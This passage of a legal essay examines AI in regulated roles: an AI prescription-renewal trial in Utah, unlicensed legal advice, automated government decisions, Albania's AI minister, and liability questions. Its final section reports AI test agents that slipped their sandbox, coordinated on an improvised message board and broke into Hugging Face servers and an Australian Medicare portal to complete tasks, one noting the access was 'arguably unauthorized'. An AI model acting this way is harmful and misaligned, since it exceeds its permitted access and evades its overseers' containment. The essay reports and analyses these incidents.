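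A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two was satisfied with the information the AI had gathered in 97% of cases. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals in every 1,000 requests, and neither doctor would be satisfied with the information in about 22 of them. In the later phases, those renewals could reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

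The true figure could be higher. Only disagreements went to a second doctor, whose opinion could improve the AI's score but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged the information the AI had collected, which makes it hard to notice questions it failed to ask. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an earlier update, covered roughly the first three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then, though outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the trial benefited patients.

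The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that each refill calls for a fresh assessment, because the dose may need adjusting, the patient may have a side effect or the drug may no longer work. The state refused a day later. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. They later set up a working group with the board.

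That reply dealt only with the first phase. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review will become occasional as the trial moves on. The American College of Physicians (2026) opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. It points out that high agreement rates do not show whether the AI misses something important, and that doctors may come to trust its recommendations too readily.

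Doctronic's main answer is that the present system also harms people. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. In its memo, the AI policy office adds that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board suggests. Doctors covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue with little review of each one, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber.

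This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a doctor now reconsiders every refill. But the office concedes the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember them, and the trial covers long-term conditions, for which a full medical record is most useful. The office nonetheless recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their records, since many Utah adults have no regular doctor.

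Seven months in, Doctronic's trial was still in its first phase. The agreement ran until late October 2026, with a possible extension of up to a year. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still described the trial alongside the state's newer ones. Utah has also moved beyond renewals by allowing an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne under doctors' oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) lists three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

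### Practising law without a licence

US states reserve the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. Definitions vary, but most cover representing another person in court and giving advice or drafting documents for someone's particular situation. Providing general information does not count as practicing law. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey go on selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions, because he had not advised any individual reader.

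Software is harder to classify than a book because it responds to the user's answers. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the owner of a website that prepared bankruptcy forms had practised law without a licence. The site worked out which property the customer could protect from creditors and supplied the legal citations. In Texas, a federal judge banned the program *Quicken Family Lawyer* in 1999, but within months the legislature changed the law so that software does not count as the practice of law if it clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An AI agent tailors its answers far more closely than either product did, so the same conversation could be unlicensed practice in one state and lawful in another if it carries a disclaimer.

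The rules on legal representation do not stop people from using software in their own cases. Federal law lets parties conduct their cases "personally or by counsel", and people who represent themselves are not practising law for anyone else. A tenant suing a landlord in federal court may therefore have an AI agent write the whole complaint. But the tenant must sign it, certifying that they have made reasonable inquiries into the facts and the law. If the agent has invented a precedent, the court can penalise the tenant.

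The tenant may not send the agent to the hearing. A friend without a law licence could not go in the tenant's place either, even with a power of attorney, and in federal court a company cannot appear without a lawyer. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in a New York appeal, played a video in which an AI-generated man began to present his argument. The judges stopped it within seconds, and Dewald had to continue in person. The presiding judge mainly objected that Dewald had not told the court the speaker was artificial. The incident therefore does not settle whether a court could allow an avatar, announced in advance, to read out a party's own words, which would be closer to using a speech synthesiser than to hiring a lawyer.

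In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, seeking to hold it responsible for what a self-represented opponent did. The opponent, Graciela Dela Torre, had settled a disability benefits claim against Nippon in 2024. According to Nippon's complaint, she later doubted her lawyer's advice that the settlement was final, consulted ChatGPT, dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to write dozens of meritless filings. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and abusing the legal process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI has said the complaint has no merit.

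Dela Torre was entitled to write and file her own motions, so Nippon has to show that OpenAI did more than supply the tool. *Reynoso* helps Nippon because, by Nippon's account, ChatGPT advised on one person's settlement and did not just explain settlements in general. But the licensing rules exist mainly to protect clients from bad advice, and Nippon was not the client. Its loss is the cost of answering hopeless motions, and judges can already penalise whoever signed them. If Nippon's theory succeeded, a provider could be practising law every time its AI answered a user's question about their own dispute, even when the advice was right.

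### Acts tied to one person

Any licensed doctor can renew a prescription and any licensed lawyer can argue a case, but some acts belong to one person only. Florida's law on powers of attorney, the documents by which people authorise someone to manage their affairs, lists several of them together. The authorised person may not vote for the principal in a public election, swear an affidavit about what the principal personally knows, or make or revoke the principal's will. (Similar limits on public officials, whose powers belong to an office, are a separate matter.)

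Some places allow one person to vote for another. In Britain, a voter who cannot get to the polling station may appoint a proxy to vote there instead. The proxy must be old enough and otherwise eligible to vote, which rules out software, and may act for at most four people, only two of whom can be voters living in the country. Because the ballot is secret, the voter cannot check whether the proxy followed instructions. American law does not allow proxies in public elections, but voters who are blind or disabled or cannot read may choose someone to help them mark the ballot, as long as the helper is not their employer or an officer of their union. Accessible voting machines already use software to do this job, reading the ballot aloud and recording the voter's choice.

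No law stops a voter from asking an AI agent whom to vote for and then voting exactly as it recommends. Although the state can require voters to cast their own ballots, it cannot make them decide independently how to vote.

In company votes, by contrast, shareholders routinely appoint proxies, and most do not attend meetings. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, lets a shareholder authorise "another person" to vote. An AI agent is not a person, but a shareholder could have one choose how to vote and submit the instructions. But company directors generally may not vote by proxy at board meetings, because the shareholders elected them for their judgement. Bracton gave the same reason for not letting a delegate delegate.

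People can get less help with sworn testimony. A witness normally testifies to personal knowledge, promises to tell the truth and risks prosecution for lying, so a friend who heard the story second-hand cannot testify in the witness's place. A company has no memory of its own, so American civil procedure lets it choose a human to testify about the information it has. Software could not take that role, because nobody can prosecute it for perjury. An AI agent can draft an affidavit, but the person who swears it is responsible for every sentence. A system's records can still be evidence if a qualified person explains or certifies how the system produced them.

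The law limits who may decide what a will says more strictly than who may sign it. Under England's Wills Act 1837 and similar statutes in the United States, another person may sign for the testator (the person making the will) in the testator's presence and at their direction. Someone acting under a power of attorney cannot decide who inherits, although an English court can make a will for a person who has lost mental capacity. The testator can also leave part of the decision to someone else, for example by giving a daughter the power to divide the money among the grandchildren after the testator's death, when she can see who needs it most.

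Online services have sold will-drafting software for years. A testator might go further and tell the executors to divide the money as a particular AI model recommends. A court could treat that instruction as a formula for working out the shares, or as an attempt to give a power of choice to something that cannot hold one. The model might also no longer exist by the time a decision was needed.

### What a better AI would change

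Competence is the main reason for reserving prescriptions and legal advice, and it is the one reason that a more capable AI could remove. If independent trials showed that patients did at least as well with an AI as with a doctor, it would be hard to argue that only a doctor can renew their pills safely. One American case comes close to defining legal work as work that a machine cannot do alone. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a lawyer on a document review project sought overtime pay, which depended on whether the job counted as practising law. Both sides agreed that tasks a machine could do entirely by itself are not the practice of law. In 2015 this covered tasks like sorting documents by keyword, but if it were applied literally today, less and less work would count as legal practice as AI improved.

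Even a proven AI would need continuing checks. Medical licensing is based on the assumption that a doctor who passed the exams will be much the same next year, but a software update can change how a system treats every patient overnight. In a commentary on Utah's trial quoted by TechTarget, Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania proposes licensing AI for medicine under common standards. Utah's slides suggest a similar approach, in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would provide continuing enforcement.

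The law also requires a licensed human so that someone is accountable, since a doctor or lawyer can be sued, disciplined and struck off. A better AI would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to answer for the rest. A legislature could make the provider liable and require insurance. Utah already has something like the power to strike Doctronic off, because it can end their agreement at any time and for any reason. For prescriptions, it therefore seems that better technology could reduce the mistakes and better law could supply the accountability. An oath is different, because the threat of punishment has to fall on the person who knows whether the statement is true.

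Some rules protect people from pressure. Secret ballots make votes harder to buy, and employers are not allowed to help their employees in the polling booth. AI could reduce some kinds of pressure. For example, an elderly woman who dictates her will to a program does not need help from a nephew who wants her house. But a more capable AI would also be better at influencing her, and its provider's interests might differ from hers. Britain limits each proxy to four voters, which keeps any one person from collecting many votes, but a single AI model could advise or act for millions of people.

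The value of personal choice doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Even if an agent could predict a citizen's vote correctly 999 times in 1,000, letting it vote would defeat the purpose of an election, which is to find out what citizens decide rather than to predict it. A citizen is entitled to change their mind on the way to the polling station.

This argument has a limit, because British law already lets a voter trust a friend to cast the ballot, and a testator may trust a daughter to divide the money. The law respects each person's choice of whom to rely on, and a voter who would rather rely on an AI agent than on a friend could say that this is a personal choice too. The better reply is that a friend has one vote and at most a few proxies, while the company behind the agent could change how it votes for everyone who uses it.

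## Government decisions made by computer: Pintarich and Albania's AI minister

A landlord may forgive a tenant's debt out of kindness, or let a program choose which tenants to forgive. A tax official does not have that freedom, because the money is the public's and the power to forgive a debt belongs to the official's post and passes to the next person who holds it. A statute creates the power, specifies who may use it and usually sets conditions.

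People who rely on what officials tell them also get less protection than they would in private business. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a local committee working for a federal insurer told Idaho farmers that their whole wheat crop qualified for insurance, but a regulation the farmers did not know about excluded most of it. After drought destroyed the crop, the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the insurer did not have to pay, although it assumed that a private insurer would have had to. An agent with apparent authority can commit a company's money, but the Court would not let a mistaken official commit public money that the law had not made available.

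### Acting in a minister's name

The maxim that a delegate may not delegate also applies to ministers and officials, but a statute can override it. Many statutes allow the holder of a power to delegate it in writing to officials of specified ranks.

Courts also recognise a large exception for government departments. During the Second World War, a British official signed a notice taking over a food company's factory. The power to do so belonged to a minister, who had not looked at the case. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld the notice. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to carry out personally, so Parliament must expect their officials to do the work. In law the official's decision is the minister's, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

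The exception does not apply if the statute requires the minister to consider the matter personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order detaining him, but the law required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally, so the detention had been unlawful.

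It is doubtful whether a program could act in a minister's name in the same way. Lord Greene's point about the volume of work supports allowing it, since a computer can process far more cases than any department's staff. But he was describing responsible officials, whom a minister can choose, question and dismiss. When the British government automated benefits, it dealt with the question through legislation. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make the minister's decisions, provided that an official is responsible for running it.

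### A tax letter from a template

Joseph Pintarich had failed to file his Australian tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the tax office told him he owed $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. (All sums in this case are in Australian dollars.) His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes what followed.

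The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. The statute gave the Commissioner of Taxation the power to waive interest. The Commissioner had delegated that power to the Deputy Commissioner, and Celantano could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He had authority to waive the whole sum but wrongly believed his limit was $75,000.

The two men spoke by phone in early December. According to Celantano's notes, he asked Pintarich to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that if Pintarich paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

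On 8 December the office sent a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter said that this "payout figure" included an estimated interest charge. Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer system generated and sent the letter. He did not read it before it went out, and could not later explain how the sentence about interest got into it. The lump sum was only $17,352.68 more than the tax, so the letter seemed to cancel almost all the interest.

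Pintarich borrowed from his bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on the last permitted day. In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. By August the bill had reached $361,222.47, and the office said it had issued the letter in error. In May 2016 it waived part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already settled the matter.

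He lost on appeal by two judges to one. The majority, Mark Moshinsky and Roger Derrington, agreed with him that the letter's natural meaning was that the office would accept the lump sum in full discharge of both tax and interest. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The letter could be the objective manifestation, but the mental process was missing because Celantano had not yet made up his mind about the interest and nobody else had considered it.

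The majority took this test from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed a decision and the court had to rule on whether it was final. Nobody doubted that the member had reached a conclusion. Duncan Kerr, the dissenting judge, thought the test worked for ordinary decisions but was a poor guide when the letter did not match what the official was thinking.

Kerr would have asked whether the office was acting within its normal practices and whether people outside it would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the necessary authority and meant to send a letter. Kerr thought the office could not have disowned the letter if Celantano had dictated it to a typist who made a mistake, then signed it without checking. Courts sometimes issue orders that do not say what the judge intended, and those orders still count until somebody corrects them.

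Kerr also found it artificial to split the letter in two. The office accepted that granting extra time to pay was a genuine decision but denied that the sentence about interest in the same letter was one.

The majority acknowledged that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases were "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this, because government departments increasingly combine human and automated work. Later developments support his view. Systems that turn an official's notes into a letter are now ordinary office tools, and those built on a language model can add sentences that aren't in any template.

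A weakness in Pintarich's case was that, between the letter and his payment, the tax office sent him three statements that still showed the full debt with interest accruing. He could reasonably have assumed that the balance would change once he paid, but a cautious taxpayer might have asked about the statements.

Pintarich and the bank could have protected themselves only by asking, because the letter could not show whether anybody had thought about the interest. That depended on Celantano's memory, his notes and his mistaken belief about his own authority, none of which they could check. A company that sent the same letter would have found it much harder to avoid being bound by it, since attribution in private contracts rarely depends on what an employee privately intended. During the appeal the judges raised possible arguments from contract and from reliance on a promise, but the majority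 ruled that Pintarich had made them too late, and Kerr agreed.

The tax office had a better way to protect public money. It could have argued that it had made a decision, but an unlawful one, because Celantano had never considered the conditions in the statute. A court would then have examined whether the waiver was lawful. The office chose instead to argue that it had made no decision at all.

### Treating the computer's decision as the official's

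A court could at least examine what Celantano was thinking. If a program handles a case from start to finish, no official reaches a conclusion about it, so under the majority's test there may be no decision. That could help someone who receives an automated demand, but someone whose application is refused by a program could have nothing to appeal against.

The statute in Pintarich's case gave the power to the Commissioner, and nobody had delegated it to the software. It would therefore not help to argue that an AI model reasons and so goes through a mental process of its own.

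Legislatures deal with this by deeming, which means telling courts to treat one thing as another. Under Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, if the head of the department arranges to use a computer program to make decisions, those decisions count as the head's own. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) count 46 such provisions in Australian statutes as of 2024. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, says in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs "express legislative authority" if it is to make a decision under legislation itself.

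A deeming clause determines whose decision it is, but does not make the decision lawful. Australia already had the social security clause when it introduced Robodebt, a scheme that spread people's annual income evenly across the year and demanded money back if the result did not match what they had reported each fortnight. Many recipients had irregular work, so the averages did not show what they had earned in a particular fortnight. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful.

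A deeming clause might not have helped Pintarich either. Such clauses typically cover programs that an agency has arranged to use for making decisions, but the tax office had arranged to use its template system only for writing letters. The letter appeared to waive the interest by accident. To protect people like him, a legislature would need a different rule, under which an agency must stand by an official letter that a reasonable person would take as its decision.

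### Automating a state of mind

Australia went further in 2026 with a law on its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities. Parliament passed it on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains the law's automation powers as they stood in July, before the Senate's final amendments. Those powers let the agency's chief executive arrange for programs to make decisions that involve discretion, evaluative judgement or even "a state of mind being formed". The law would then treat the program's action as the chief executive's for all purposes, which is in effect the conclusion that the *Pintarich* majority could not reach.

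The bill gives programs much less freedom than this suggests. Before automating a judgement, the chief executive must publish a procedure specifying the circumstances in which the answer will always be the same. The chief executive must also be satisfied that those circumstances are objective enough for a program to identify. For example, a program could approve a piece of equipment if it costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Any case outside the listed circumstances goes to a human.

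In this design, a human exercises the judgement once, in advance, and the program applies it many times. An AI agent that weighed each person's evidence itself would not fit. But more capable software can identify more circumstances, so the boundary between applying a judgement and making one could shift. An official might one day be satisfied that a program can tell whether a therapist's report supports a request, which is much closer to judging the case.

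The agency handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day, so it cannot have a person decide each one. Brennan and her colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney accept that automation could help but object to its reach. They say that, to their knowledge, no earlier Australian law had expressly authorised automating discretionary decisions. They want discretion to stay with humans unless automating it clearly benefits the person concerned. German law is stricter than the Australian bill. Germany's general statute on administrative procedure allows fully automated decisions only where another law permits them and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement.

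The critics also point out that only the chief executive may replace a program's decision with a better one, so ordinary staff who notice a mistake cannot fix it themselves. In the July version, the chief executive can backdate the replacement to the day of the original decision, and the replacement need not favour the person affected. Somebody in Pintarich's position could therefore receive a valid decision from the computer and later lose its benefit. One alternative is the special power in Australia's migration law that lets the minister replace certain computer decisions with more favourable ones.

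A human can take part in the process without making the decision. Brennan and colleagues describe plans for disability assessments in which an assessor would interview the applicant and a tool would calculate the support plan. An assessor who disagreed with the result could not change it, only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. By Willis's test, officials who are not allowed to depart from the result are not directing their own minds to the decision, even though one of them has met the applicant.

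Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, although the Robodebt commission urged the government to consider one. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government said the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework, according to Pollock (2026), *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal agencies, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. From 10 December 2026, a narrower rule requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose automated decision-making in their privacy policies.

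### Albania's AI minister

Australia's statutes attribute a computer's decision to an official. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appeared to give a computer system an official's title when he presented Diella as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella began as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. The state's information technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

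Despite the announcement, the presidential decree only made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. It did not make the software an office-holder who could sign orders or answer to a court. Such a decree also could not by itself change the procurement statute, under which the public bodies that are buying decide on tenders. A construction firm that lost a road contract because of Diella's assessment could still bring a complaint against the ministry or council that ran the tender.

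The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. The constitution's text supports the objection, because only someone eligible to be a member of parliament may become a minister, and members must be Albanian citizens. Ministers are also personally responsible for what their departments do, and a human minister can face questions from parliament or criminal charges from prosecutors.

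The government answered with a video played in parliament, in which an avatar of Diella said that the constitution is about institutions that serve the people, not about flesh and blood, and that Diella would help people without replacing them. This does not address the rule on who may be a minister. A stronger defence, based on the decree, is that Rama holds the responsibility and Diella is something he operates. But that defence works only if Diella is not really a minister. The government won its confidence vote with 82 votes, while the opposition refused to take part.

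If Diella were legally a minister, the reasoning in *Carltona* would lead to the odd result that officials would act in the name of a program, which would have to answer to parliament for them. If Rama is responsible instead, the question is the ordinary one of how much of each decision he or another official actually makes. The government did not explain at the time what human oversight there would be.

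A year later, prosecutors were investigating the agency that developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. The allegations are unproven and concern the agency, not the software's decisions. They still bear on Rama's case for Diella, because moving tenders from corruptible officials to a program gives more influence to whoever builds it and sets its criteria. Rama defended the project at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, presenting Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

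### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan would normally have such an effect. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a ban that applies even if the person never objects.

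The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Governments mostly need the third exception, so Article 22 encourages them to legislate expressly, much as Australia's drafting guidance does.

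An organisation cannot avoid the article by having someone approve whatever the computer produces. European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so approval by an assessor who could not alter a support plan would probably not be enough. The Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

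The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, for which the organisation needs either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers make regulations about what that means.

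A British council could therefore automate parking permits for residents fairly freely, but would face the stricter conditions if it used medical records to decide who gets a permit for disabled drivers. A council in the EU would need one of the three exceptions to automate either permit, if a refusal would significantly affect the applicant.

Neither version would help much in this section's two main disputes. A construction company cannot use Article 22 against Diella, because the article protects only human beings. Pintarich is a human being, but a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision would be little use to him, because he wanted to keep the computer's result and was complaining that a person had reconsidered it.

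## Agents that break the law while doing a task: the Hugging Face intrusion

In the disputes so far, the software did roughly the kind of thing somebody wanted, such as making a purchase, answering a customer or writing a letter about tax. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI says no human had told them to do so.

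OpenAI had built these agents and was running them for its own purposes, not for a consumer, so it was both the provider and the user. That makes the case simpler in one way, because nobody has to divide the blame between two companies, but it is still hard to say which law OpenAI broke.

### The break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. No OpenAI model had yet solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these rarely gave up. Some got onto the internet, shared what they found on an improvised message board,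 and began looking for answers in other companies' systems.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

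The agents gained nothing from this effort. Most of them already had the right answer but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes how Hugging Face contained the intrusion, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own. The accounts conflict on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and that it traced the activity to Hugging Face the next day. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

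### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system a month earlier, but few people knew about it yet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

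OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late warning (Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026)). The agent may also have compromised three other government systems. Albanese said the government did not believe, at that stage, that the agent had reached any personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)). OpenAI said it had found no evidence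 of access to patient records. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The Medicare case is in some ways more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agent had an ordinary research task of the kind people give to commercial AI agents every day. One might expect hacking in ExploitGym, which is a hacking test.

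### Nobody who meant to break in

Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that a human who knowingly did what these agents did would have committed a crime under the CFAA. The Act is difficult to apply to the agents because it punishes a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. Proving "access", the issue that decided Amazon's case against Perplexity, is probably not an obstacle here, since OpenAI's own systems ran the agents without going through a customer's browser.

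The agents left records that look like evidence of intent. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while reasoning about Hugging Face, and went on to mention the risk and the goal. It would be close to a confession if a human engineer had written it. But a court cannot convict an agent, and a model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it reached its decision.

OpenAI's staff intended the agents to hack the software in the test, not Hugging Face. The company can also be a defendant, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. One American appeals court has let a jury combine what different employees knew, but knowing that agents were misbehaving is not the same as intending to enter Hugging Face's servers.

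The closest precedent also involved an experiment. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to spread quietly across the early internet. It copied itself far faster than he had expected and brought down computers around the United States. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA because the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the harm. OpenAI's case differs because Morris designed his program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried, though not very well, to contain its agents.

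A prosecutor might try to show that OpenAI deliberately avoided learning the truth, which American courts can treat as knowledge. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps not to confirm it, so overlooking a warning is not enough.

Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but the CFAA applies that standard only to damage that follows an intentional break-in. Above the Law, a legal news site, doubts that the test was criminally reckless. It compares removing a model's safeguards to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, and notes that labs routinely remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. The comparison is partly fair, but a carmaker that had seen cars leave the track in earlier tests would be expected to build a better wall before the next one. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Department of Justice to prioritise CFAA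 cases against people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully, but the order doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

British law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real harm to computers should also be an offence.

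The gap in the criminal law covers only cases where no human wanted the break-in. Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a rival's server is as guilty as if they had typed the commands, since the agent is just the tool. A legislature could close the gap the way traffic law handles dangerous driving, by punishing people for the risk they took, whether or not they wanted anyone to get hurt. For most accidents, though, it is more useful to ask who pays for the damage.

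### A wrong without a wrongdoer

If a human security tester at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a work assignment, Hugging Face could have sued the tester and probably also OpenAI, under vicarious liability. The tester would have been disobeying orders, but a forbidden shortcut is often still within the scope of employment.

The facts fit this pattern rather well. The agents were doing the task OpenAI had set, on its equipment, and the break-in was a misguided attempt to finish it. But the majority in *Bird v DP* held that vicarious liability only passes on a liability that somebody else already has. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a tort for which OpenAI could be vicariously liable.

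A court could instead attribute the agents' acts to OpenAI, as UNCITRAL's Model Law does for contracts, and treat OpenAI as having entered the servers itself. But a buyer can owe money under a contract without being at fault, whereas most torts require fault as well as an act. Attributing the agents' acts to OpenAI would not establish that OpenAI was at fault.

As a result, OpenAI may be better off for having used software instead of a human employee. An employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits at work, even if it hired carefully and supervised well. With an AI agent, the victim has to prove that the company itself did something wrong, unless some form of strict liability applies.

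### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Negligence is the most natural claim because it does not require that anyone intended the break-in. A claimant has to show that OpenAI owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of harm.

It would be hard to predict that this model would attack this company on a particular weekend. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that the unpredictability of language models makes foreseeability hard to apply, since neither a developer nor a user can know which actions an agent will take. Other scholars reply that a court should ask whether failures in general were foreseeable, and that anyone who builds these systems can foresee that some will fail, even if nobody can foresee a specific failure. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but thinks it does not settle how to divide fault among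 several parties.

On either approach, the evidence against OpenAI is strong. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the security team rebuilt the affected system and the tests resumed, although those leading the response did not realise how the agents had been communicating. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act earlier. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint.

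OpenAI's best answer is that hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. An agent leaving a note in the wrong place is very different from hundreds of agents taking over another company's servers. But by July, OpenAI had seen agents get past the barrier meant to make the test safe. A careful company would have found out how before restarting the test.

The type of loss would be a harder problem for Hugging Face. American courts generally do not let a claimant recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove people out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. Much of Hugging Face's loss was money spent on investigators and repairs. It could argue that taking over a server damages the server, but it would have to win that argument before the warning signs mattered. OpenAI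 could also try to reduce what it owed by pointing to weaknesses in Hugging Face's security.

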